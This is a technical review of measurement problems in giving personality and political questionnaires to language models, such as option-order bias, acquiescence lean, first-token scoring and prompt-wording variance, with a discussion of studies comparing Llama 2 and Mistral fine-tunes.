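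The table gives the average shift in percentage points. A positive number is a shift in the direction usual for people. People favour options listed first, are less willing to "forbid" something than to "not allow" it, tend to agree with leading questions, and move to the mild options when the middle one is missing. An asterisk marks a shift too small to distinguish from zero.

| Change to the question | 7B base | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B chat | 70B base | 70B chat | Solar 70B |
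|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options in reverse order | +24.9 | −9.8 | +45.8 | −9.3 | +5.1 | −0.5* | −9.7 |
| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | −60.4 | −7.1* | −55.1 | −7.3* | −42.2 | +4.0* | +6.8* |
| Leading question | +1.9 | +1.1* | −11.9 | +1.9* | +7.3 | +11.1 | +18.5 |
| Middle option removed | +1.1* | +20.1 | −3.5 | +21.3 | +12.2 | +26.5 | +17.5 |

A tendency to pick option A would explain the largest numbers. "Yes" was option A both when the question asked about allowing something and when it asked about forbidding it. A model that nearly always picks A would answer yes to both, which gives a large negative score in the second row. It would also pick whatever came first in the list, which gives a large positive score in the first row.

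The chat models were less sensitive than their base models to most of these changes but more sensitive to spelling mistakes, which hardly affect people's answers. In 29 cases, a spelling change significantly affected both a base model and its chat version. The effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of those cases, and 81% larger on average. Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the differences to RLHF because they found no clear effect of instruction tuning alone, though they note that Solar and Llama-2-chat were trained on different data.

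The last two columns matter most for comparing fine-tunes of the same base. Llama-2-chat 70B and Solar share a base, but reversing the order of the options had almost no effect on Llama-2-chat, the official model, and shifted the results for Solar, the community model, by nearly ten points. A tester who used only one order could mistake this effect for a difference in the opinions the models express.

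### A lean towards one end of the scale

Shuffling the letters leaves another problem in place. Some models favour high or low ratings whatever the statement, and ordinary scoring counts part of this habit as personality. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two with a simple model of how an answer arises. Let t be the trait and b the lean, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ignoring random error,

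answer to a normal item = t + b

answer to a reversed item = 6 − t + b

Reversing the second answer for scoring leaves t − b. With f normal items and r reversed items, the trait score is therefore

score = t + b × (f − r) / (f + r)

If half the items are reversed, the lean cancels out. On the BFI, which reverses few of its openness items, the openness score is t + 0.6b and the agreeableness score is t + 0.11b. Two siblings with identical traits and leans half a point apart would differ by 0.3 points in openness and by less than 0.06 in agreeableness. A reader might conclude that fine-tuning had made one model more open without changing its agreeableness.

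Working from the raw averages, before any reversal, a tester can recover both quantities:

t = 3 + (normal average − reversed average) / 2

b = (normal average + reversed average) / 2 − 3

Meyer and colleagues measured how much 56 instruction-tuned models lean toward particular answers regardless of what an item says. They used a 300-item Big Five inventory in which 40% to 60% of each trait's items are reversed. The lean accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five of the models, including Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave the same number for all 300 items. The lean was weaker in the proprietary models but still present. It was stable within each model, so averaging over repeated tests will not remove it.

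*Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests on language models, reports an earlier study whose results looked more encouraging. In it, GPT-3.5 and the LLaMA fine-tune Alpaca 7B came close to human levels of consistency, meaning that their answers to different items about the same trait agreed. But a steady lean toward one end of the answer scale can produce this agreement without any trait. Across 29 scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that models' apparent consistency fell as the share of reversed items rose (a correlation of −0.95). Their sample spanned many model families and included no base models, so the lean could account for more or less of the variation among fine-tunes of a single base model.

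### The first token and the written answer

Reading letter probabilities is quick, but it assumes that the letter the tester records is the answer the model would write. Suppose a chat model would reply "Sure! I would choose A." Its most probable first token is "Sure" at 95%, while "C" has 0.6% and "A" has 0.4% (invented figures). The tester compares only the option letters and records C, although the model would have written A. Refusals cause the same problem, since their first word is usually "I" and the letters' tiny probabilities are a poor guide to what follows.

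In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They gave 414 questions about public issues to three sizes of Llama-2-chat, two versions of Mistral's 7B instruct model and the larger Mixtral. They asked each question with ten option orders and four instructions, which ranged from a request to choose an option to a demand that the answer start with a letter. They then trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies to identify which option each written reply chose, or whether it was a refusal. The classifier was 99% accurate in testing.

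The first-token choice and the written answer disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-chat 7B and 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, since the 7B model refused as many as 51.4% of the questions, but a good deal remained when refusals were excluded. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the mismatch was also 51.4% for Llama-2-chat 7B, and it was between 10% and 15% for the two Mistral 7B models. Llama-2-chat 7B's measured accuracy on MMLU was 41.0% when its written answers were scored and 34.9% when its first tokens were scored.

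Showing the model an example of the desired format can bias the recorded answers toward the one in the example. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question whose answer was "C", the first-token method recorded "C" about 85% of the time for Llama-2-chat 70B. With an instruction to start with a letter, the figure was 32%.

In five of the six models, written answers also changed less when the options were reordered. Part of Llama-2-chat 7B's consistency probably comes from its refusals, because a model that declines a question in all ten orders counts as perfectly consistent. Even so, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the bias toward option "A" from first-token probabilities, so people who read a chat model's full replies may see less of it than those figures suggest.

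### Why one prompt is not the same test for two siblings

If these errors were equal in both models, they would cancel when one score was subtracted from the other, but fine-tuning makes that unlikely. Each model learns its own chat template, way of opening a reply and tendency to answer with a bare letter. A model trained on chatty ChatGPT answers may begin with "Sure" where the other begins with "B", and a first-token test will then misread one more often than the other.

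Testers can send both fine-tunes identical text or put the questions in each model's own template. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) combined these approaches, as is common. It gave all models the same opening instruction, but asked tuned models a direct question in their own template and gave base models a statement to complete. *LLM DNA* (2025), which traces family relationships between models from their outputs, argues that omitting the template is fairer when comparing chat models with base models. Omitting it raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, which is small compared with the reported standard deviations of about 5 points. The argument also suits tracing ancestry better than measuring personality and values, because people normally use a chat model with its template.

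Using the chat template may affect the size of a gap between two models more than its direction. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well base and instruct versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 agreed with a reference ranking. The instruct version did better at every size, with or without the template, but adding the template greatly increased the margins of the 3B and 7B instruct models. Personality scores may behave differently, so a tester has to check.

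In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's BFI answers change between equivalent prompts. They used five equivalent versions each of the instruction, the items and the option symbols, and ran every combination on 13 open models of up to 14B parameters, with each model playing five characters described in five ways. Switching between two equivalent prompts typically moved a model's answer to a single item by between half a point and a full point. Changing the instruction or the symbols usually mattered more than paraphrasing the item. The Llama models were especially sensitive to the symbols and the Qwen models to the instruction. Averaging eight or ten items into a trait score cancels some of this movement, but what remains could easily exceed 0.3 points.

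Stability also depends on the base model. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play characters through conversations on different topics and found that the characters' values stayed more stable in the Mistral family than in the Llama 2 family, though less stable than in people. Comparing two Llama 2 fine-tunes may therefore take more prompts than comparing two Mistral fine-tunes.

### A worked example with ten wordings

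*The Ethics Engine* (2025), which describes a system for giving psychological tests to models, presents an optimistic interpretation of this variation. A model may give ten different answers to ten wordings of a question, but their average can still reveal an underlying tendency. Whether averages reveal a difference between two fine-tunes depends on how the gap between their scores varies across wordings. The invented scores below illustrate this. Models X and Y share a base and answer one agreeableness scale under ten wordings. Each score is the average of 100 runs.

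| Wording | Model X | Model Y | Gap (X − Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.7 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 3.3 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 3.5 | +0.3 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 3.6 | −0.3 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 3.6 | +0.4 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 3.2 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.3 | +0.4 |
| Average | 3.7 | 3.5 | +0.2 |

X scores 0.2 points higher than Y on agreeableness on average, but across the ten wordings X's score ranges over 0.8 points and Y's over 0.6. The gap has a standard deviation of about 0.40 across wordings, so the standard error of the average gap is 0.40 / √10, or about 0.13. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.48, so the two models could be equally agreeable, or Y could be slightly more so.

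Suppose the tester had used only wording 3 and repeated it 100 times. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the gap is 0.15 × √(2/100), or about 0.02. The tester would report that X is more agreeable by 0.8 points, give or take 0.04. Another tester who used only wording 9 would report, with equal precision, that Y is more agreeable by 0.4 points. Each result would be correct for the wording used, but neither tester could generalise from it to other wordings.

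More runs cannot fix this, because they reduce only one of the two sources of error. With w wordings and n runs of each,

variance of the average gap = (variance between wordings) / w + (variance between runs) / (w × n)

In the example, the variance between wordings is about 0.16 and the variance between runs of the same wording is about 0.045. Ten wordings with 100 runs each give a standard error of 0.13. Forty wordings with one run each reduce it to 0.07, with only 40 runs per model instead of 1,000.

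Pooling all 1,000 runs as if they were independent would be even worse, because it gives a standard error of about 0.01, roughly a tenth of the true figure. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing model evaluations, warns against the same mistake with repeated answers to the same item. Standard errors that account for the repetition can be more than three times as large as the ones testers usually report.

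Setting the temperature to 0 makes a test look more reliable than it is. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that a model then repeats itself almost perfectly, but that these conditions may be the least like ordinary use. Tosato, Lemay and colleagues (2024) found in *Personality at Scale* that BFI scores varied over 100 runs even at temperature 0 when they shuffled the order of the questions, though less so in larger models.

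### What a sound comparison needs

The tester should choose the wordings before seeing any scores and give all of them to both fine-tunes. They should vary the instruction, the phrasing of the items, the option symbols and the order of the options, since each has changed scores in at least one of the studies above. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measuring the reliability of AI ratings, stresses that deciding which prompts count as acceptable is a substantive choice, and that choice affects the result. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), rewriting the questions changed scores more than changing a line of role-play framing did, so a tester who made only small changes would overestimate the models' stability.

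A small pilot can show how many wordings to use. If the gap's standard deviation across wordings is 0.4, as in the example, estimating the gap to within 0.1 points takes about 60 wordings. A few runs of each wording are enough at the temperature people normally use.

The tester should run the test on each fine-tune twice, once in its own template and once in a plain format shared by both. The system message should be empty or the same throughout. If the fine-tune that scores higher in one format scores lower in the other, the tester can attribute each gap only to the models' behaviour in that format, not to their character in general.

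The scale should have equal numbers of normal and reversed items, and the tester should report the trait and the lean separately. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier alternative, reversing the answer scale for half the items, but they have not tested it. The BFI is still usable if the tester calculates both from the raw averages, although two reversed openness items are too few for a precise result.

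For chat models, the tester should score the written reply, check the scoring against a hand-labelled sample, and count refusals and invalid replies separately. The tester then calculates the difference between the two fine-tunes' scores for each wording and bases the confidence interval on how much that difference varies between wordings. If the interval excludes zero in both formats, the fine-tunes differ in how they answer the questionnaire, though not necessarily in how they treat users.

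## Personality questionnaire results for Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tunes

La Cava and Tagarelli studied what personality open chat models have by default and whether a prompt can change it. Their 12 models include three 7B fine-tunes of Mistral (Mistral-Instruct v0.1, NeuralChat and Dolphin) and two of Llama 2 (Llama-2-chat and Vicuna v1.5), although they did not set out to compare models that share a base.

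Each model answered the BFI and a 60-item test from the website 16Personalities. A typical item is "You regularly make new friends", with seven options from "Agree" to "Disagree". The website turns the answers into one of 16 four-letter personality types.

| Letters | Contrast |
|---|---|
| E or I | Extraversion or introversion |
| S or N | Sensing (attention to concrete facts) or intuition (attention to ideas) |
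| T or F | Thinking or feeling as the basis for decisions |
| J or P | Judging (a preference for planning) or perceiving (a preference for flexibility) |

The researchers ran both tests repeatedly at temperatures of 0.01 and 0.7, using the same instruction for every run of a given test. These runs, especially those at 0.01, reveal little about how the scores would change if the instruction were worded differently.

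### Default types and traits

At the lower temperature, most of the 12 models came out as ENFJ, a type that La Cava and Tagarelli associate with teachers, and all 12 types ended in J. Llama-2-chat was ENFJ, and NeuralChat and Dolphin appear to have been as well. Mistral-Instruct came out as ESFJ and Vicuna as ENTJ, so each differed by one letter from the models above that share its base model.

Raising the temperature to 0.7 left Llama-2-chat at ENFJ but spread Vicuna's results over several types. In later tests at 0.7, Mistral-Instruct came out as ENFJ more often than ESFJ, so the S, the only letter that had set it apart, was not stable.

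The BFI gives more detail. La Cava and Tagarelli show most of the scores only in charts, but the percentage changes they report from a later experiment narrow down the missing numbers. For example, NeuralChat's agreeableness rose by 25% to the maximum of 5 when a prompt described an agreeable person, so it must have started at 5 / 1.25 = 4.0. Vicuna's openness rose by as much as 56.2%. Since no score can exceed 5, it started no higher than 5 / 1.562 = 3.2. The table gives the scores at the lower temperature, with a dash where the published numbers set no limit below 5.

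| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 4.5 | – | – | – | – |
| NeuralChat | at most 4.0 | at most 4.0 | at most 3.9 | 4.0 | at most 3.1 |
| Dolphin | 4.0 | 3.5 | at most 3.6 | at most 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 4.7 | at most 3.8 | at most 4.3 | at most 4.7 | at most 2.4 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | at most 3.2 | at most 4.2 | at most 4.0 | – | at most 3.0 |

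The clearest gap is in openness, where Llama-2-chat scored at least 1.5 points higher than Vicuna. Strongly agreeing with every item inflates openness more than any other BFI trait, but only to 4.2, so Llama-2-chat must have disagreed with at least one reversed item to reach 4.7. Vicuna's score is close to the 3.0 that a model gets by always choosing the middle option, so it may reflect neutral answers more than answers that reject new ideas.

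Dolphin's neuroticism score of 3.0 stood out because the other models tended to score low on this trait. A 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so the score does not mean that Dolphin described itself as anxious. Its conscientiousness and extraversion scores were also fairly close to the midpoint. Dolphin's profile looks flatter than a typical assistant's. This would fit Hartford's filtering of its training data, but a habit of choosing middle options would produce the same pattern.

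Raising the temperature increased Vicuna's neuroticism by 35% and reduced its agreeableness by 17%. Vicuna's openness rose by 10% while Llama-2-chat's fell by 10%, so the gap between their openness scores could have been as small as 0.7 points at a temperature of 0.7.

Some of these scores also depend heavily on the choice of questionnaire. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave models both the BFI and a 300-item Big Five test under 1,250 combinations of prompt wording and background description. If both tests measure the same traits, their scores should correlate. The average correlation was 0.59 for Llama-2-chat 7B but only 0.28 for Mistral-Instruct v0.1, so Mistral-Instruct's high openness on the BFI is a poor predictor of its score on another test. For the base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the correlation was about zero,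 so comparing these base models with their fine-tunes by questionnaire is nearly meaningless.

### Telling a model who to be

In their next experiment, La Cava and Tagarelli assigned each model a personality. They used the system message to tell the model that it was a human of a certain type and to describe that type's strengths, relationships, suitable careers and reactions to stress. The model then took the type test, and they counted how often the result matched the assigned type. They did the same with the BFI, describing one trait at a time. They ran each combination of model, personality and temperature 30 times.

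The table shows the share of type tests that matched. The last five columns show how much each BFI score changed at the lower temperature when the system message described someone high in that trait.

| Model | Match at 0.01 | Match at 0.7 | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
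| NeuralChat | 0.58 | 0.50 | +21% | +25% | +25% | +25% | +62% |
| Dolphin | 0.65 | 0.63 | +23% | +40% | +38% | +24% | +47% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.06 | 0.10 | −3% | +31% | +7% | +6% | +80% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 0.06 | 0.12 | +50% | +19% | +12% | −2% | +67% |

At the lower temperature, Mistral-Instruct tested as ESFJ whichever type the system message assigned, so it matched only one of the 16 assignments (0.06). NeuralChat matched nine of the 16 types in every run and Dolphin matched ten. Without an assigned personality, the three fine-tunes differed by at most one letter, so they differed more in how they responded to an assigned one.

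The two Llama 2 siblings also scored 0.06, although the system message did affect their answers. Vicuna's type changed from its default, ENTJ, to ENFJ under all 16 descriptions. Llama-2-chat came out as ENFJ under nine descriptions and gave other results under the remaining seven, but these rarely matched the assigned type. The score counts only matches on all four letters.

The models' BFI scores changed, especially for neuroticism. The percentage changes are not a fair measure of which model followed the description better, because some scores had more room to change than others. Llama-2-chat's openness started at 4.7 and could rise by only 6%, whereas Vicuna's could rise by more than 50%.

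In La Cava and Tagarelli's tests, adding a job to the personality description sometimes helped the model adopt the personality. When told to be an INTJ scientist or chief executive, Llama-2-chat matched that type in every low-temperature run. Its score of 0.06 therefore reflects one way of describing a personality and doesn't show that the model is unable to adopt one.

Mistral-Instruct's result looks suspicious for a different reason. At the lower temperature, none of its average BFI scores changed with any of the five trait descriptions or the 15 versions that added a job. Models usually change at least a few answers when a tester rewords the instruction, so a long description of a new personality should have had some effect. A likely explanation is that the description never reached the model. If the software dropped the system message when it applied Mistral AI's chat template, Mistral-Instruct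 would have received the same bare question every time.

Results for Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral AI, support the suspicion that the software dropped the system message. Mixtral also barely responded to the system messages, but Serapio-García and colleagues, who put the description in the ordinary prompt, rated the same version neutral to good at adopting levels of all five traits at once. This doesn't prove the suspicion, but a technical fault may explain part of the difference between Mistral-Instruct and other fine-tunes of the same base model.

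La Cava and Tagarelli instead attribute the gap to training. They credit NeuralChat's success to the SlimOrca dataset and DPO, and Dolphin's to its lack of "alignment" and its choice of datasets. Each explanation fits only one of the two models. Hartford describes no DPO stage for Dolphin, and Intel does not report filtering NeuralChat's data the way Hartford filtered Dolphin's. Both models were trained on Orca-style explanations by GPT-4, which could have taught them to follow detailed instructions, but that effect can't be separated from the other differences in this study. La Cava and Tagarelli acknowledge that they could not measure the effect of each part of the training.

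### Problems with the type test

The 16Personalities test is modelled on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which is popular in career counselling but has a weak reputation among academic psychologists, who mostly use the Big Five. The Big Five places people on scales instead of sorting them into types. Many people score near the middle of an MBTI scale, where changing one or two answers can change a letter, and people who retake the test often get a different type.

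The same problem affects comparisons between siblings. Suppose one model's answers are 51% towards feeling and its sibling's are 49%. The test labels the first F and the second T, although they are almost identical. A third model at 95% gets the same F as the first. The single letters that set Mistral-Instruct and Vicuna apart could therefore reflect a large difference or a trivial one.

The 16Personalities version is also not the official test. La Cava and Tagarelli used it, and consider it a reliable alternative, because they needed around 20,000 tests and the official one costs about $60 each time, or $1.2 million in total. *Machine Mindset* (2023), which describes models deliberately trained to have particular personality types, concedes that the MBTI questionnaire has "inherent limitations". Researchers still use these tests. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026), for example,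 uses the same 60 items as La Cava and Tagarelli.

An official form of the MBTI gave broadly similar results. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, tested 11 pairs of base and tuned models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. Each item offered a choice between two answers, which reduced the influence of a general tendency to agree. Most base models and most tuned models leaned towards extraversion, intuition, feeling and judging. Tuning increased extraversion in eight pairs, sensing in nine and judging in eight.

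The base models' ENFJ results are weak evidence that the type has a source other than chat training. Zhang and colleagues measured how well a model's answers agreed when they swapped the two options, using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. With the format they chose, kappa was between 0.2 and 0.31 for Llama 2 and below 0.14 for Mistral. To compensate, they averaged 30 runs with shuffled options, which gave stable averages. But an average of 52% still produces a letter, even if the position of the options determined most of the individual answers. They also used the Chinese version of the test for every model, which may not suit Llama 2 and Mistral well.

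### Choices in everyday situations

In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue that asking a model to describe itself is the wrong approach. Their test, TRAIT, uses questions about what someone should do in a particular situation. They had GPT-4 expand 71 questionnaire items, including those in the BFI, into 1,600 descriptions of personality, then turn each description into five scenarios, drawing on a large database of everyday events. This produced 8,000 questions, 1,000 for each of the Big Five and three antisocial traits.

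In one extraversion scenario, a person who walks to clear their head finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful. Two of the four answers are extraverted, such as continuing to walk with friends, and two are introverted, such as walking alone. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model gives its highest probability to an extraverted answer. To reduce position bias, Lee and colleagues present the options in two orders and average the probabilities. Two psychology graduates checked 200 questions and correctly identified the intended trait level of the answers 97.5% of the time.

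TRAIT is useful here because it covers several models from each base. Tulu 2 is a Llama 2 fine-tune from the Allen Institute for AI, and Zephyr is a Mistral 7B fine-tune from Hugging Face. Each has a version trained with SFT alone and a version with DPO added. The scores below are averages over three prompt wordings.

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
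|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 69.2 | 75.6 | 55.1 | 53.2 | 33.9 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 60.4 | 81.6 | 47.2 | 76.2 | 38.9 |
| Tulu 2 7B, SFT only | 63.2 | 85.8 | 35.3 | 76.0 | 20.2 |
| Tulu 2 7B, with DPO | 61.9 | 85.9 | 35.0 | 75.4 | 22.0 |
| Mistral 7B base | 70.6 | 86.0 | 41.3 | 73.8 | 18.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.2 | 49.3 | 87.8 | 31.7 | 72.4 | 35.6 |
| Mistral SFT | 64.6 | 92.0 | 35.3 | 73.7 | 23.1 |
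| Zephyr (Mistral SFT with DPO) | 56.2 | 90.9 | 35.2 | 67.2 | 40.0 |

All six tuned models scored lower than their base for openness and extraversion and higher for conscientiousness. Tuning raised agreeableness only in the Llama 2 family, although Lee and colleagues report that it makes models more agreeable. The Llama 2 base model scored 53 for agreeableness, close to the 50 that a model would get by ignoring the scenarios, while the Mistral base model already scored 74. Part of Llama 2's apparent gain may therefore come from learning to answer the questions at all.

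Under each of the three wordings, both official models scored higher on neuroticism than the SFT-only fine-tunes of the same base model. Mistral-Instruct v0.2 also scored about 15 points lower on openness than Mistral SFT.

Lee and colleagues conclude that SFT has a large effect on personality and preference optimisation only a marginal one. Their Tulu 2 results support this, since DPO changed none of the eight traits by more than three points under the wording they analysed, but their Zephyr results do not. Adding DPO to Mistral SFT raised neuroticism by between 12 and 21 points, depending on the wording, and lowered agreeableness and openness under all three wordings. Preference optimisation is therefore still a possible cause of any gap between an official model and an SFT-only fine-tune of the same base model.

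DPO also affected how often Tulu 2 answered questionnaire items. Under one wording of the BFI, the SFT version declined to choose an option for 11% of the items and the DPO version for 95%. A tester who scored only the valid answers would be comparing a nearly complete test with answers to two or three items.

Lee and colleagues also ran Llama-2-chat without a system message. It scored 76 instead of 60 for openness, 58 instead of 47 for extraversion and 26 instead of 39 for neuroticism. For the other models that appear in both sets of results, these scores differed by no more than two points, so the missing system message probably caused the differences. Using Llama-2-chat's scores without the system message would reduce its neuroticism gap with the SFT version of Tulu 2 from 19 points to six, and widen the extraversion gap from 12 points to 23.

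### Whether TRAIT supports the questionnaires

TRAIT supports the general finding that fine-tunes of the same base model get different scores, but it does not confirm the particular profiles. Llama-2-chat 7B is the only fine-tune in both studies, and the two studies' results for it disagree. Lee and colleagues did not test Vicuna, NeuralChat or Dolphin, and they used a later version of Mistral-Instruct.

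The studies disagree first on Llama-2-chat's BFI scores. Lee and colleagues' scores, converted to the usual five-point scale, were 3.8 for openness and 3.3 for neuroticism, while La Cava and Tagarelli found 4.7 for openness and at most 2.4 for neuroticism. The two groups used different prompts and methods, which was enough to produce gaps of about 0.9 points on both traits, comparable to some of the gaps between fine-tunes of the same base model.

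The extraversion results are harder to reconcile. The type test classed nearly all the chat models as extraverts, and Zhang and colleagues found that tuning usually made models more extraverted. On TRAIT, however, the tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models chose the extraverted answer less than half the time, and less often than their base models. A model may describe itself as sociable because that suits a friendly assistant, yet still advise a user with a deadline to skip a party. If so, the tests measure different things, and at least one of them should not call what it measures "extraversion".

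TRAIT also weakens the impression that Mistral AI's instruct models cannot take on a personality. When Lee and colleagues prompted Mistral-Instruct v0.2 to be high in openness, it chose open answers in 78% of the scenarios, compared with 7% when they prompted it to be low. For Llama-2-chat the figures were 89% and 54%, a much smaller difference. Mistral AI may have improved this ability between versions 0.1 and 0.2, so the result does not show why version 0.1 failed. A simple way to find out would be to give version 0.1 the same descriptions in the user's turn instead of the system message.

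## Political test scores of base, official and community models

Political tests provide more evidence about base models than the personality questionnaires do, but less about community models. In his 2024 study, Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. He gave each model every test ten times, sending each item in a fresh conversation. He put the item between an opening phrase picked at random from a set of 18 and a closing phrase picked at random from a set of 28. The closing phrase pushed the model to choose an option. GPT-3.5 then matched the reply to one of the test's answers, and if it found no match, Rozado asked again, up to ten times.

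On the PCT, the chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, well inside the left-libertarian quadrant. Most of the other tests gave similar results. On the US edition of the iSideWith quiz, the models' answers matched the Democratic and Green parties more closely than the Republican and Libertarian parties. On the UK edition, they were closer to Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than to the Conservatives or the Democratic Unionists. The results barely changed when Rozado lowered the temperature to 0.1, allowed longer replies and dropped the closing phrase, although the models then gave more unusable answers.

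Scores also varied little between runs, typically by 6.7% of the average for chat models. This is only weak evidence that wording matters little, because each run mixed many wordings. If one phrase made a model slightly more agreeable to every statement, a test using only that phrase would show its whole effect in the score. With a new phrase for each of the PCT's 62 items, the effects mostly cancel, and their contribution to the variation between runs shrinks by a factor of about √62, or eight. The mixing makes Rozado's averages more trustworthy, but it also makes it harder to see how much a single wording could change them.

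### Too few siblings in the 2024 sample

Rozado wanted a varied sample, so he avoided near-duplicates. His sample includes models from the Llama 2 and Mistral series and at least one community fine-tune, OpenHermes 2.5. He plots the individual scores and reports averages across all 24 models, without grouping them by base.

The groups are too small to support firm conclusions. Across the 24 models, the standard deviation was 1.74 points on the economic axis and 1.63 on the social axis. If the scores are normally distributed, two models picked at random would differ on average by about 2 points on the economic axis (1.13 × 1.74) and 1.8 on the social one. A 2-point gap between OpenHermes and Mistral AI's own instruct model would therefore be no larger than the average gap between two random models, and a gap of 0.5 could easily be a coincidence. It would take several fine-tunes from each of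 several bases to show that models with the same base score more alike than models with different bases.

OpenHermes gave an unusable answer less than 1% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4, which often replied that it had no political preferences. Rozado repeated the question until GPT-4 answered or the attempts ran out. OpenHermes's score therefore comes almost entirely from first replies, while part of GPT-4's comes from replies given after one or more refusals. The same difference could arise between two fine-tunes of the same base model if the community one is trained to comply and the official one is trained to decline.

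### Why the base models' centrist scores are weak evidence

As noted earlier, the base models scored near the centre, a result that Rozado calls inconclusive. His checks show why.

Base models gave unusable answers 42% of the time, compared with 11% for chat models. Asking each question up to ten times hides this problem in the final results. If each attempt fails 42% of the time, all ten attempts fail for only about one item in 6,000, so nearly every test looks complete.

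The answers that GPT-3.5 accepted were often doubtful too. Rozado read a sample of replies and compared his own reading with the automatic label. They agreed on 93% of 119 chat-model replies but on only 56% of 110 base-model replies. The formula for kappa, the measure used earlier for the MBTI answers, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.91 for the chat models and 0.41 for the base models. By back-calculation, chance alone would have produced agreement on about a quarter of the base-model replies.

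Noise of this kind pulls a score towards the centre, because random answers to these tests average out near zero. If a share s of the recorded answers reflects a real leaning and the rest are random, then roughly

measured score = s × real score

If s is roughly equal to kappa, a base model with a true economic score of −4 would measure as −1.6. If the model's own answers are also partly random, the score would be closer still to zero, which could explain why the base models scored about the same as random answering.

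A score near zero can come from opinions, noise, or a habit, such as picking the first option or agreeing with everything, that happens to produce as many right-wing answers as left-wing ones. Rozado thinks the base models' answers fall on both sides and cancel out, which seems right, but contradictory opinions, noise and habit could each produce the same score.

### Measuring politics without a questionnaire

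Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, tried to avoid the problem by having models write freely. He tested 20 chat models and six base models with three methods that need no multiple-choice answers, then added three political tests for comparison.

The first method compares a model's vocabulary with that of US politicians. Rozado counted two-word phrases in speeches in Congress from 2010 to 2022 and looked for phrases that one party used much more than the other. If Republicans used a phrase a times and Democrats b times, and their counts for all other phrases were c and d, its partisanship is

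χ² = (ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

which is zero when both parties use the phrase equally often relative to everything else they say. He kept the 1,000 most partisan phrases for each party, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. He then measured how far the model's use of these phrases was from each party's, with a standard distance between two sets of frequencies P and Q:

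JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

A model's score is its distance from the Democrats minus its distance from the Republicans, so a negative score means its language is closer to the Democrats'. All the chat models scored below zero, as did the base models, though by a smaller margin.

For the second method, Rozado asked the models for policy recommendations on 27 topics, 30 times per topic, and had GPT-4o mini label each reply as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. For the third, he asked them for commentary on 290 politicians, judges and journalists, had GPT-4o mini rate the tone from −1 to +1, and compared the average tone towards figures on the left and on the right. In both tests, the chat models again leaned clearly left and the base models leaned left more mildly. His separate study, *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European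 Perspective*, found the same pattern in policy recommendations for the EU, with more than 80% of the chat models' recommendations leaning left.

The base models still scored near the centre on the three political tests, even though Rozado put several neutral questions and answers in the prompt before each item to show what an answer looks like.

Free writing and forced-choice tests can give different results because a base model can continue an essay about immigration more easily than it can answer a test item. Even a rambling essay contains phrases to count and a tone to rate. A test item yields only one answer, and if the model misinterprets the format, that answer does not measure its politics. If this explanation is right, the mild lean is real but the tests do not detect it.

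The three methods also measure something other than agreement with a policy, and each has a disputable neutral point. A text can mention gun violence often while opposing gun control. Rozado also suggests that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, in which case an apolitical text would score slightly Democratic. He noticed that a model he had trained on right-leaning writing used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones. He validated the method on a million news articles from 48 outlets, and the scores had a 0.80 correlation with independent ratings of the outlets' bias. This supports the method's ranking of texts from left to right, but it doesn't show that a score of zero is neutral.

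Policy recommendations have a similar problem. One of the prompts asks how the United States could refine its policies on a topic. This invites proposals for government action, which a labeller may tend to class as left-leaning, and an argument for leaving things alone would be an odd answer to the question. A model's tone towards public figures depends on its politics, but also on which figures are on the list and what they have done.

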